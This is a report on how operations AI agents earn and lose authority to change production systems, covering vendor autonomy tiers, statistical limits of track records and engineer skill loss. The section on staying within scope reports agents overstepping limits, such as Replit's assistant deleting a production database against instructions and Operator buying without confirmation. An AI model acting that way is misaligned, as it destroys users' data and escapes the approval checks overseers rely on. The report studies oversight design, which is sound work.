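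The safety dimension doesn't directly measure harm to a service. A rollback that breaks payments may stay within every boundary and use only permitted tools. If it counts as one wrong task in 50, it lowers the agent's accuracy score by two points and its overall score by half a point. An agent with an accuracy of zero and perfect scores elsewhere would still have 75 points, enough to stay in T3 if it was already there. It would probably lose points on other dimensions too, but a company adapting the template for operations should measure harmful actions separately and give that measure its own limit.

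Malik's network agents have to meet a threshold on every measure for a minimum period. The measures are success rate, time to resolution, false positives, automatic rollbacks and human overrides. Separate thresholds suit production changes better than an average of the measures, because a fast agent can't compensate for frequent rollbacks.

### A vendor's principles

NeuBird, which sells an operations agent, calls its rules "Earned Write Access" and offers them as an open standard. NeuBird's *Earned Autonomy* describes four levels. At L0 the agent only recommends, and at L1 a person approves every change. At L2 and L3 the agent makes routine fixes automatically within policies the customer has approved. NeuBird's L1 resembles Google's L2, so a buyer who compares only the numbers could grant more authority than intended.

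To move up, an agent must identify the correct root cause more than 94% of the time, operate within a bounded blast radius, and have its changes rolled back automatically if measurements worsen. The customer grants write access for particular services and procedures, and the agent can't extend its own permissions. These conditions are sensible, and the limits on scope are more specific than AWS's tiers.

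The 94% figure is less useful because NeuBird doesn't say who judges the root causes or how many incidents the figure covers. A correct diagnosis also doesn't guarantee a correct mitigation, as Clark and colleagues' tests showed, so an agent could pass the threshold for diagnosis and still choose too many bad rollbacks.

The page also contradicts itself about approval. Its closing commitments include "Every state-changing action is approved by a human at the boundary", but it also describes L2 and L3 agents acting automatically. A customer could reconcile the two by treating approval of a policy as approval of every action under it, but that is a much weaker promise.

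### Where a threshold could come from

Several schemes require an acceptance rate near 95% before they give an agent more authority. Jarmak traces one such cutoff, 95% of proposals approved without changes, to a practitioner's article that gives no measurements to support it. The Agentic Trust Framework, which the Cloud Security Alliance promotes, has four levels from "Intern" to "Principal". According to a summary by Agentic Trust, one of the promotions between levels requires more than 95% acceptance over at least four weeks.

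A company can derive its own cutoff from the break-even formula. Let x be the share of proposals that match a verified mitigation. Assume that those work and, as a cautious simplification, that all the others do harm. Then q is x, p is 1 − x, and acting at once is better than asking when

x > d·H / (c·T + d·H).

In the original rollback example, c·T is $12,000 and d·H is $144,000, so the agent needs to be right at least 92.3% of the time. Changing a single figure moves this cutoff considerably.

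| Case | Share that must be correct |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 92.3% |
| Approval takes 5 minutes | 96.6% |
| Harm costs $480,000 | 96.0% |
| Approver catches 90% | 94.7% |
| Approver catches 20% | 80.0% |

A fixed 95% cutoff would be too strict for the original case and too lenient if approval took five minutes. The 80% in the last row is too low because, with such a poor approver, the company should also compare letting the agent act with ignoring it. If an immediate success saves 40 minutes over an engineer working alone, that comparison gives a cutoff of 85.7%. Some wrong proposals do no harm, so these cutoffs are stricter than necessary. A company would also need to see enough proposals to know that the agent meets the cutoff.

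Weber and Taneja also require an agent to be improving. They divide its work on one skill into windows of equal size and, for each, calculate the correction rate, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct. To be promoted, the agent must have a rate that is below a set limit and lower than it was three windows earlier. Read literally, this rule excludes an agent that has never needed a correction, because its rate can't fall below zero. A company that borrows the rule should stop requiring improvement once the rate is low enough.

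Their formula also requires a person to authorize the promotion. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) likewise treats autonomy for each kind of task as an explicit decision that the team records and can revise. A person can consider facts missing from the score, such as a database migration planned for next month. She also decides once for each action class, during working hours, when an hour's delay doesn't prolong an outage.

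### Losing authority

Most schemes make demotion easier than promotion. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that include AI systems, recommends at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third, but lets any team member demote the system without formal approval. In Weber and Taneja's scheme, the software automatically demotes an agent when quality drops, but the agent needs new evidence and a new human decision to regain its level.

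The rollback example shows why the asymmetry can make sense. With a 5% chance of harm, acting at once is better than asking by $1,200 per proposal, so an unnecessary demotion costs the company that much. If the chance of harm has risen to 10%, asking is better by $6,000, so a late demotion costs five times as much per proposal as an unnecessary one.

A company can still demote too readily. Suppose it requires approval again after any harmful action, and the agent must then make 50 more proposals before another promotion. An agent with a 5% chance of harm acts alone about 20 times between demotions, so it has authority for only 20 of every 70 proposals, or 29%, even though an agent with that rate should always act alone. A better rule would demote the agent immediately after severe harm, but otherwise only when its rate of harm rises. Weber and Taneja use a rate to keep ordinary errors from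 moving an agent back and forth between levels.

Malik describes demotion at two scales. If too many repairs fail in one category of incident within a set time, the agents lose a level for that category only, so they can continue with work they do well. If failures rise across all categories, as they might after a faulty model update, the whole system can return to only giving advice. Repeated human overrides prompt a review.

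Agentic Trust summarizes harsher demotion rules. One critical incident returns an agent to the lowest level, and three minor incidents in an evaluation period lower it by one level. Google can downgrade a single request or revoke L3 for every agent, but its white paper describes no rule for returning one scenario to L2 when its results worsen.

Written demotion rules can also protect useful automation. Pan (2026), in *Let the Agent Answer the Page First*, argues that without them one bad episode can lead to a permanent ban. If a team has agreed beforehand what authority the agent will lose after a harmful restart, the team has less reason to revoke the agent's authority to perform rollbacks as well.

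### Agent, action class or service

AWS calculates one score for the whole agent, which can hide poor performance on uncommon actions. Suppose 45 of an agent's last 50 actions are restarts, all correct, and five are rollbacks, two of them wrong. Its accuracy is 96%, and with perfect scores on the other dimensions its total is 99. That is well within T4, although the agent gets 40% of its rollbacks wrong.

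The same problem affects an agent's first promotion. At T1 it can only read, so its first 50 actions include no changes. If its record of reading is good, it moves to T2, where it can make low-risk changes without approval. Jarmak rejects using a record in one class of action as evidence for another. She writes that hundreds of clean restarts are no evidence that an agent can replace credentials safely. She also always requires approval for classes where a mistake would be so harmful that no realistic record could justify the risk.

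Microsoft grants authority by trigger, the type of alert or task that starts the agent. Its documentation suggests watching the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks, then switching a trigger to autonomous mode if people consistently approve the resulting recommendations, though it recommends review mode for production incidents. This is convenient because an engineer can see which alerts the agent handles well. But the same alert can lead to a restart one week and added capacity the next. If the agent proposed only restarts during the trial, the engineer has no evidence about how it handles adding capacity, and autonomous mode may let the agent do it anyway.

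A track record for each service is also too broad, since one service can be safe to restart and dangerous to roll back. Tracking each combination of action and service is more accurate but leaves little evidence for each one. Four kinds of action and 50 services make 200 combinations, so if the agent makes 600 proposals a year, each combination averages three.

A workable compromise is to pool results from similar targets. The shop could keep one record for restarting small services that store no data and another for rolling back releases that leave the database unchanged. It could then exclude services with known weaknesses, such as a fragile cache, without waiting for the agent to cause an outage there. The Google outage of June 2025 shows that target size should also be part of how these groups are defined.

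When one agent delegates an action to another, AWS's template limits the action to the lowest tier of any agent in the chain. Otherwise, an agent without permission to restart a service could delegate the restart to a more trusted one.

### What a change should reset

A track record applies only to the combination of model, prompt and tools that produced it. Jarmak says that changing any of these reopens the question of whether the agent can be trusted to act without approval. Agentic Trust's summary goes further, with the evaluation starting over whenever the model changes.

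Fully resetting an agent's record after every change could leave it with little authority. If an action class needs 50 proposals for promotion and the company gets five a week, promotion takes ten weeks. If the company replaces the model every 13 weeks, the agent can act alone for only three of them. The company might then keep an old model to preserve its record, even if a newer one would make fewer mistakes.

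Replaying old incidents can shorten the process. *Soei* (2026) proposes this for coding agents. An agent would earn a level for each class of task on a fixed set of tests, and would automatically lose it if an error measure passed its limit, for example after a model upgrade. Google uses its nightly tests to decide whether to release a new version. AWS runs a fresh set of tests after a change to the prompt, configuration or tool definitions, and one unauthorized tool call in an adversarial case blocks the release. If safety falls below its floor in production, the system restores the last stable version.

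Replays can't fully substitute for new evidence, because a saved incident doesn't respond to the agent's actions. For example, a new model might choose the same restart as the old one but check for recovery too soon and restart the service again. When the model changes, the company could return every action class to L2, replay past incidents, and then require fewer live proposals than it would for a new agent. It could also let the old version keep its existing authority while the new one only makes proposals, and compare the two.

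A smaller change may justify resetting only some of the agent's permissions. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes recording which evidence each permission depends on, so that a change reopens only the permissions it affects. If the shop rewrites its instructions for choosing a rollback version, the agent loses its authority to perform rollbacks without approval but may keep its authority to perform restarts. When the shop adds a new tool, the agent should start with no authority to use it without approval. The shop should also retest the existing classes of action, because the agent may now choose the new tool where it used to choose a restart.

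The record can become outdated even when the agent stays the same. Shajari distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it still applies. In one example, a trading agent passes its tests in calm markets, and then the market becomes volatile. The test results are still correct, but they no longer justify the same trading limits. Likewise, 200 good restarts of a service are weak evidence about the next one if developers have since added a cache that takes ten minutes to fill. Sato's draft proposal for an internet standard would also reduce the authority of an agent that has not demonstrated its performance for months.

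When an agent loses authority, the loss should also apply to its actions that are already waiting to run. Shajari gives each state of an agent's authority a version number and checks it again when an action takes effect. In the paper's example, the system authorizes an order under version 41. The agent's limit shrinks while the order is in a queue, which changes the version to 42, so the final check rejects the order. An operations agent needs the same check if it loses permission to roll back while a rollback is waiting for another deployment to finish. Shajari tested the mechanism only with simulated trading.

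### The missing promotion data

No operator or vendor discussed here has published how many action classes its agents gained or lost, and why. Malik comes closest, describing a production deployment and listing measures for promotion, but he gives no thresholds and doesn't say how often agents were promoted or demoted. We therefore can't tell whether the demotion rules were ever applied or whether they would have stopped a failing agent in time.

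A product's default settings may also give an agent authority before it has any track record. Microsoft suggests that customers who want to validate the agent first run new response plans in review mode, but new plans default to autonomous mode. A customer who accepts the default lets the agent act without approval on incidents it has never handled in that customer's environment.

Even a count of promotions would show only that companies had extended their trust. Bilal and colleagues found no dedicated long-term study of how people work with an operational language-model agent. The most useful figure would be the harmful-action rate for each action class before and after promotion, with the "before" rate including harmful proposals that engineers rejected. If agents did much worse alone than expected from their records, the promotion rules would need to change.

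## How much a track record can prove

AWS's template scores an agent on its last 50 actions, and other schemes require several weeks of good results. Whether either is enough depends on how high an agent's harmful-action rate could be without showing up in the record. That upper limit is easiest to calculate when the record contains no harmful actions.

### A clean record

Let p be the share of an agent's executed actions that do harm. If the actions are independent of each other, the chance that n in a row are harmless is (1 − p)^n. An agent that does harm 5% of the time has a 7.7% chance of getting through 50 actions cleanly, and one that does harm 10% of the time has a 0.5% chance. Fifty clean actions are therefore strong evidence against a rate of 10% but weaker evidence against 5%. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the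 time. The highest rate left solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so the limit is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Clean actions | 95% upper limit on the harmful-action rate | Time needed at ten eligible incidents a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 1 month |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5 months |
| 299 | Just under 1% | 30 months |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% | 25 years |

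Fifty clean actions are only just enough to meet the 5.8% break-even rate in the earlier rollback example. If approval took five minutes instead of 12, the break-even rate would be 2.4%, and the agent would need 122 clean actions, about a year's worth.

Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that 95% confidence means software with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit. If a company tries out 20 action classes that each do harm 5.8% of the time, it should expect one of them to complete 50 actions without harm by luck.

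Restarting the count after each harmful action also invalidates the calculation. An agent with a 5% harm rate will eventually complete 50 harmless actions in a row, after about 240 actions on average. By then it will have done harm about 12 times, and none of those harmful actions will appear in the 50-action window.

One harmful action among 50 raises the upper limit on an agent's harm rate from 5.8% to 9.1%, and getting below 1% then takes 473 actions instead of 299. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds the same sensitivity to a single failure in a more general model. Even an agent with a 1% harm rate has a 40% chance of doing harm at least once in its first 50 actions, so a rule that demands a perfect record will hold back many good agents. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles,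 Part I* (2026) still uses such a rule, certifying a vehicle at a chosen confidence level only if it passes every test case.

A looser standard is defensible for a company that cares only about average costs. The break-even formula compares averages, so such a company should use its best estimate of p instead of a pessimistic limit. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a formula for an observer who starts with no idea of the success rate. It implies an expected harm rate of 1/(n + 2) after n clean actions, which falls below 5.8% after 16 actions and reaches 1.9% after 50. The stricter limit suits a company that could not absorb unexpectedly high losses, and it leaves some margin for the considerable flaws in real records.

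### Experience with aircraft and reactors

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when software began to control aircraft and nuclear plants. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. If testers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

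Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion about software that has run for a time t without failing. If the observer had no earlier reason to trust it, the software has a one in two chance of running for another t without failing. By an equivalent calculation, an agent with 50 clean actions has a 51/101 chance, or just over half, that its next 50 will also be clean.

Finding and fixing faults gives diminishing returns, because the ones that cause errors most often show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. An agent's instructions could contain similar faults, such as a rollback rule that fails only when two particular releases overlap.

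Most operations agents don't need the reliability of a flight-control system, and a track record can realistically establish a limit of 1% or 5%. But the older argument applies to rare disasters. In the earlier example, a $10 million loss occurred about once in 1,000 proposals. The company would need about 25 years of clean actions to bring the limit on such losses down to that rate, so it can't learn from the record whether its agent could cause one.

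### Starting with some evidence

A company usually has some idea of how good its agent is before the first live action, from tests or an earlier version. Bayesian methods combine this prior belief with the record. For example, a class of rollbacks might do harm either 1% of the time, which is acceptable, or 6%, which is not. The chance that fifty actions are all clean is 60.5% in the first case and 4.5% in the second.

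| Belief in the 1% rate beforehand | Belief after 50 clean actions |
|---|---|
| 20% | 77% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 80% | 98% |

These percentages are probabilities that the rate is acceptable, unlike the classical 95% confidence level. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that people base decisions on both kinds of confidence, although their meanings are radically different.

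A conclusion about reliability can depend almost entirely on the observer's prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an observer who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand. The test adds so little evidence that she has to start out believing what she hopes to show. An operations team is in the same position if it wants to show from 50 actions that an agent's failure rate is below 0.1%.

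Conservative Bayesian inference makes it harder to choose a convenient prior. The assessor states only what she can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. She considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least confidence in the software. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the approach to the probability that software will keep running without failure, which is closer to what a company wants to know before it stops requiring approval.

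### Actions that depend on each other

Both the classical limit and the Bayesian table treat actions as independent, but actions often are not. Suppose an agent restarts 50 copies of a program across ten incidents, and the restarts within each incident either all help or all do harm. The company then has ten independent observations rather than 50, and the limit rises from 5.8% to 25.9%.

Harm can also cluster over time. While developers are moving a service to a new database layout, every rollback may be dangerous, but rollbacks may be safe for months before and after. Salako and Zhao model this with two numbers, the overall chance of failure and the chance that one failure is followed immediately by another. An agent with an overall harm rate of 5% has a 7.7% chance of 50 clean actions in a row if its actions are independent. If half of its harmful actions are followed immediately by another,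 the chance is 26%, and if nine in ten are, it is 73%. A poor agent may therefore have a clean record only because it hasn't yet worked through a bad period.

Salako and Zhao also examine an assessor who mostly believes that tests are independent but allows a 5% chance that failures cluster. Under the most pessimistic prior consistent with her beliefs, her confidence at first grows almost as fast as it would if the tests were independent. It then peaks and falls towards zero, even though every test succeeds. A very long perfect record makes ordinary unreliability less plausible, but it does nothing to rule out tests that were too easy or a checker that missed the failures. A company with 2,000 clean restarts should therefore check that its log would have shown a harmful one.

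### Easy incidents, weak labels and missing outcomes

Operators have good reason to start with easy incidents, as Google does by letting its agent act alone only in minor ones, but this makes the record less informative. In the earlier example, the agent did harm in 2% of routine incidents and 17% of unfamiliar ones, or 5% overall. If the company tried the agent only on routine incidents, the agent would have a 36% chance of completing its first 50 actions without doing harm. Even 299 clean actions from the full mix would include only about 60 from unfamiliar incidents, so the upper limit on the harm rate in those would be 4.9%.

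The agent also selects which incidents it handles, by escalating those it is unsure about. This causes no problem as long as it escalates the same kinds of incident after promotion. If the company later lets the agent act at lower confidence, it will handle incidents that the old record doesn't cover.

A clean record also means little if nobody recognizes harm. When reviewers would notice only some of the harmful proposals, the company has to divide the limit by the share they would notice. For 299 proposals without a rejection, this gives:

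| Harmful proposals that reviewers would reject | 95% upper limit on the harmful-action rate |
|---|---|
| All | 1.0% |
| 60% | 1.7% |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | 7.3% |

In the last case, the company would need 2,202 proposals without a rejection to get below 1%. Measured outcomes make better labels than approvals, because a drop in successful payments is measurable whether or not anyone read the proposal carefully.

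However, a track record includes outcomes only for actions that ran. Suppose an agent makes 299 proposals, engineers reject 12, and the other 287 do no harm. Nobody knows whether the 12 would have done harm, so the share of harmful proposals could be anywhere from zero to 4%, even before allowing for chance. The company could find out by running the rejected proposals on a copy of the service, if the copy is realistic enough.

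### A record that belongs to an older model

A company that has ten incidents a month and replaces its model every 13 weeks collects about 30 actions per model. If all 30 are clean, the limit is 9.5%, which is above the break-even rate. If the company counts only the current model's actions, it may never have enough evidence for promotion.

Giving full weight to the old model's actions is not safe either. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, so good results from before the fix don't limit the damage afterwards. A new model may be better on average and still mishandle a kind of rollback that the old one got right.

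Some research on autonomous vehicles gives partial credit for evidence gathered before conditions changed. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle moves from a setting where dangerous situations make up 14% of its exposure to one where they make up 9%. After 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, confidence that the vehicle meets its target is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises this only to about 89.9%, and the gain then levels off because the starting assumptions limit it.

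Counting the old model's track record toward an updated model requires a stronger assumption. In the vehicle example, we can compare how dangerous the two settings are, but nobody has a similar measure for the difference between two language models. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarizes work that applies evidence from one software version to the next by assuming the new version is better. For an operations agent, the company needs to find out whether that assumption is true.

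### Consistency across repeated runs

An agent may handle an incident well once and badly the next time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* by running 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks such as web research and one of simulated customer service. Where possible, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers.

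One study scores consistency on each task as (2s − 1)², where s is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs, or fails in all five, scores 1. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Consistency was low for every model, and overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, even as accuracy rose. Across runs, models tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. This could matter in operations, where draining a site before adding capacity elsewhere may cause an overload that the reverse order would avoid.

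The tasks did not include production incidents. The newest models tested were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so current agents may be steadier. Rabanser and colleagues also used one agent design per benchmark, and a different design might change the results.

The zero-failure limit still holds when an agent's results vary between runs of the same incident, because it applies to the average over all incidents and runs. But the company should then replay each incident several times. A consistent agent's errors are easier to manage, since the company can find the incidents the agent gets wrong and exclude them.

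Agents could make up for some of their inconsistency by escalating incidents if they knew when they were likely to fail. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models' stated confidence matches their average success rate better than older models' did. Newer models were also generally better at telling their own successes from their failures on customer service tasks, but not on the assistant tasks, where some of the latest models did worse. An agent that averages 90% confidence and resolves 90% of incidents may still fail to escalate the particular incidents it will get wrong.

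### Staying within scope

Resolving its assigned incidents well doesn't show that an agent will stay within its authority. Rabanser and colleagues cite two agents that seemed capable in internal assessments but overstepped their authority in use. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without its user's confirmation.

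A record of outcomes can miss a less visible breach. If the shop's agent rolls back the checkout program and also changes an alert threshold that it has no authority to touch, payments recover and the log records a success. To find the breach, the company has to compare every command the agent issued, including those that other software blocked, with the agent's permissions.

Rabanser and colleagues score compliance in this way, separately from success. A language model searches the full record of each customer-service run for violations such as unauthorized changes or skipped identity checks, even if no harm followed. The most capable model from each provider had the highest compliance score, so more capable models do seem somewhat more likely to stay within scope. Serious violations were rare but did not disappear. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score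 because an average would hide rare, severe violations.

The zero-failure limit also applies to scope, but the company should count only incidents in which the agent had a reason to exceed its authority. Suppose the quickest fix in 20 of 299 incidents was in a service the agent was not allowed to change. If the agent never broke the rule, the upper limit on its breach rate in such incidents is 13.9%, not the 1% calculated from all 299. Permissions enforced by other software protect against breaches better than a long record does, although they can't stop an agent from using a permitted command for the wrong purpose.

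### Ways to need less time

A company can collect evidence faster by pooling results. Thirty services with ten incidents a month each would produce 300 actions in one month, which would take a single service 30 months. But the limit applies to the average across services. If one service had a harm rate of 20% and the other 29 had none, the average would be 0.67%, and the bad service would still have an 11% chance of completing ten actions without harm. Pooling therefore works only if the services are similar in the ways that matter, and Littlewood and Strigini note that software engineers have no convincing measure of similarity. A vendor could pool actions across hundreds of customers, but their systems would differ even more.

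Replaying past incidents is quicker still, and the company can include hard cases that come up only once or twice a year. But replays don't add new incidents, so an agent that runs through 60 incidents five times has completed 300 runs but faced only 60 situations. Replays may also overstate how well an agent performs if it has already seen the answers. Google's agent, for instance, draws on examples of how experts investigated similar incidents, so a fair test would have to exclude any incident that supplied an example.

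Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and observe that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test environment and the program that judges the results are trustworthy. An agent could pass 3,000 replays because the judging program doesn't detect damaged orders.

Fault injection has the advantage that the system responds to what the agent does. It can also supply evidence about rare failures. If retry storms make up 2% of incidents, a company with ten incidents a month would need about 125 years to see 299 of them, whereas a test system could produce that many in days. But the results would cover only retry storms like the ones the testers built. To estimate an overall harm rate, the company would also have to weight each type of fault by how often it occurs in production.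 *Behavioral Safety Assessment* similarly fits its vehicle test scenarios to data on human driving.

AWS's template does some of this testing in live operation by adding made-up cases with known answers to a small share of the agent's traffic. Software checks whether the agent used the expected tools in the expected order and avoided forbidden ones. This shows how the agent behaves in its current configuration, but a made-up incident can't show how a real service would have reacted to a restart.

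The remaining option is to reduce the loss from a harmful action so that less evidence is needed. With the other figures from the rollback example unchanged, the number of clean actions needed to meet the break-even rate depends on the cost of harm as follows:

| Average cost of a harmful action | Break-even harm rate | Clean actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| $480,000 | 2.9% | 102 |
| $240,000 | 5.8% | 50 |
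| $120,000 | 11.7% | 25 |
| $60,000 | 23.3% | 12 |

Halving the loss roughly halves the evidence required. For safety-critical systems, Littlewood and Strigini likewise recommend designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to depend on extremely reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers may never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also need separate safety mechanisms.

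A loss cap is useful only if it works when the agent fails. The company has to test the cap too, but a fixed rule such as "no more than 5% of machines at once" is much easier to inspect than a language model.

The company can then raise the cap as evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* summarizes work on autonomous vehicles in which Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping." They tie each stage of deployment to a conservative estimate of the chance of running without failure over a limited future period, so early mistakes happen while exposure is small. An operations agent could begin by restarting small services and move to larger ones. At each stage, the company would be assuming that results on smaller targets predict results on larger ones, which was not true of the restarts in Google's June 2025 outage. It should therefore require some new evidence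 at every size instead of promoting the agent on its earlier record alone.

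## What operators allow today and what remains for the engineer

Few published policies let an operations agent change production without approval during a serious incident. Most let the agent investigate freely but require a person to approve each change. Google makes an exception for minor incidents. Microsoft lets its customers choose, with a default that favours letting the agent act without approval.

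### Current policies

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) advised customers to give its DevOps Agent only read permissions. On 25 August 2026, AWS let the agent make changes, and Takayama (2026) tested the feature that week in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. An operator must approve every change. The agent then gets temporary credentials that work only for the approved operation, and it refuses deletions even if the operator approves them. The feature's standard set of permissions, AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), likewise covers only "operator-approved mutations".

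In one test, the agent added a missing network route after Takayama approved the change, and the application recovered. In another, Takayama deleted the network rule that let the application reach its database. The agent planned to restore the rule but couldn't, because the command was not on AWS's list of supported actions. On-call engineers need to know in advance which actions are unsupported, because they will have to make those changes by hand.

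AWS announced a successor, Ops Agent, in December 2026. According to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026), an AWS vice president said it can help investigate and resolve issues, which leaves open whether it needs approval. According to The Decoder's *AWS says AI agents lack business context and security*, another AWS service, Continuum, which deals with security vulnerabilities, requires human approval at first, but customers can later let it apply defined fixes without approval.

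LegalZoom, an online legal-services company, requires a person to approve every change to its production data. In a stricter version of its process, the approver must be someone other than the proposer. The software also rereads the data just before applying an approved change, and rejects the change if the data has changed since the proposal. LegalZoom admits that waiting for approval is overhead for frequent, low-risk changes. It treats the two-person rule as adjustable, since a small rotation may not have a second person available.

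| Agent | Date | May do alone | Needs approval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Operator | Undated | Mitigate minor incidents | Critical operations | Papapanagiotou and colleagues |
| Azure SRE Agent, ReadOnly | 2026 | Investigate | Makes no changes | Microsoft |
| Azure SRE Agent, Review | June 2026 | Investigate, send emails and messages | Changes to Azure infrastructure | Microsoft |
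| Azure SRE Agent, Autonomous | June 2026 | Make any change its permissions allow, except blocked commands | Commands it lacks permission for | Microsoft |
| AWS DevOps Agent | August 2026 | Investigate | Every change | Takayama |
| Kiro team's investigator | August 2026 | Investigate, post a diagnosis | The next step | Somarouthu |
| LegalZoom | Undated | Propose changes | Every change to production data | LegalZoom |

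Everyone in the last column except Takayama is describing their own company's product or practice.

Microsoft's defaults have changed the most. In July 2025, Microsoft told customers that the agent needed their approval for any action. In March 2026, the plans that tell the agent how to handle incidents defaulted to Review mode. An agent-wide setting, which also defaulted to Review, limited what any plan could do. By June, the plans defaulted to Autonomous, and the agent-wide setting applied only to plans with no mode of their own. A customer who left the agent on Review could therefore create a plan that acts without approval just by accepting the plan's default mode.

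New agents can only read Azure resources until the customer grants them more access. Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations* suggests starting with write access to a single resource, but its examples of commands the agent can run include one that assigns access rights. AWS's standard permissions exclude changes to identities and credentials, and a customer using Autonomous mode should choose a role that excludes them too.

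Other vendors advertise results instead of permissions. Komodor claims its Kubernetes agent solves about 30% of cases alone. Resolve AI calls one of its products Primary On-call and claims a much higher rate, although that rate includes alerts the agent merely closes. Customers can't tell from a success rate or a product name which changes an agent may make without asking.

### How many companies use these permissions

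Microsoft reports more than 1,300 agents running across its own services and more than 35,000 incidents mitigated. That averages about 27 incidents per agent, roughly half the 50 clean actions required in the earlier rollback example. Microsoft doesn't say how many of the mitigations went ahead without approval.

AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told a conference in December 2026 that many companies still have people monitor their agents and approve actions one by one, according to inside-it.ch's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen*. He had a commercial reason to call this a limitation, because he was launching Greenlight, a product that checks agents' actions against formal rules, but his account is consistent with the policies in the table. Delta Air Lines, which helped develop Greenlight, said at the same conference that its agents work under human supervision. Delta also built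 a switch that can cut off an agent within seconds if the agent's evaluation scores cross a threshold.

Garman argued for formal rules because small errors add up. In ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, he says an agent with a 0.1% error rate per step has about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps successfully. The exact figure is 36.8% if the errors are independent and any one of them makes the task fail. A mitigation usually takes far fewer steps. Over 20 steps, the same error rate gives a 98% chance of success, so the quality of the diagnosis probably matters more than accumulated errors.

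There appears to be no independent survey of how many companies let operations agents change production without approval. Such a survey would have to cover permissions for particular actions, because a company that says it "uses" an agent may only let it read logs.

### What happens to the engineer's skills

When an agent resolves an incident alone, no engineer gets practice from it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues accept this and consider it counterproductive to artificially preserve manual intervention skills that don't scale. They want engineers to design the limits on agents, curate the Golden data and govern what agents may do.

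Palcuie, the Anthropic reliability engineer, says he hasn't resolved the problem of how engineers will learn. In his view, senior responders are good because they have had incidents go badly before and have watched other people debug. He asks what an engineer learns from approving a successful rollback that the model suggested. Junior engineers would also lose the easier incidents they normally train on, and could misjudge how to respond to a large one that the model can't fix.

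Palcuie also worries about incentives. Teams fix the causes of their pages partly because they don't want to be paged again. If an agent restarts a leaking program every night and nobody wakes up, the leak may stay in the code for years. But he calls on-call duty a tax on people, and hopes models will take over the obvious rollbacks so that engineers can concentrate on prevention.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator gets little practice because the automation usually works, and then has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge also noted that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned by running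 them manually, and that their successors would not have that experience.

In *The Ironies of AI²*, a talk for reliability engineers, Reed (2026) applies these ironies to AI in incident response. A speaker in another talk, published by InfoQ, describes a related irony, in which companies put engineers on call for their expertise but then tell them to "just run the runbook" (the written procedure), so some never learn anything else.

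Suppose eight engineers share ten incidents a month, so each handles 15 a year. If an agent resolves 80% of them alone, each engineer handles only the three a year that the agent couldn't resolve.

### Evidence of skill loss

Slides from a 2026 conference talk, published by USENIX, list declining skills among senior engineers and missing skills among junior ones as risks of using agents in incident response. This is a practitioner's warning, and nobody seems to have measured the effect in on-call teams, so the best evidence comes from other professions.

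In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots still flew reasonably well by hand, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next step and recognizing instrument failures. If on-call engineers are similar, they will remember how to run a rollback after a year without doing one, but may be slower to notice that the agent's diagnosis doesn't fit the evidence.

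Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics began using it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences between patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop. The result also may not apply to engineers, because spotting a growth on a screen is a different skill from working out why a service has failed.

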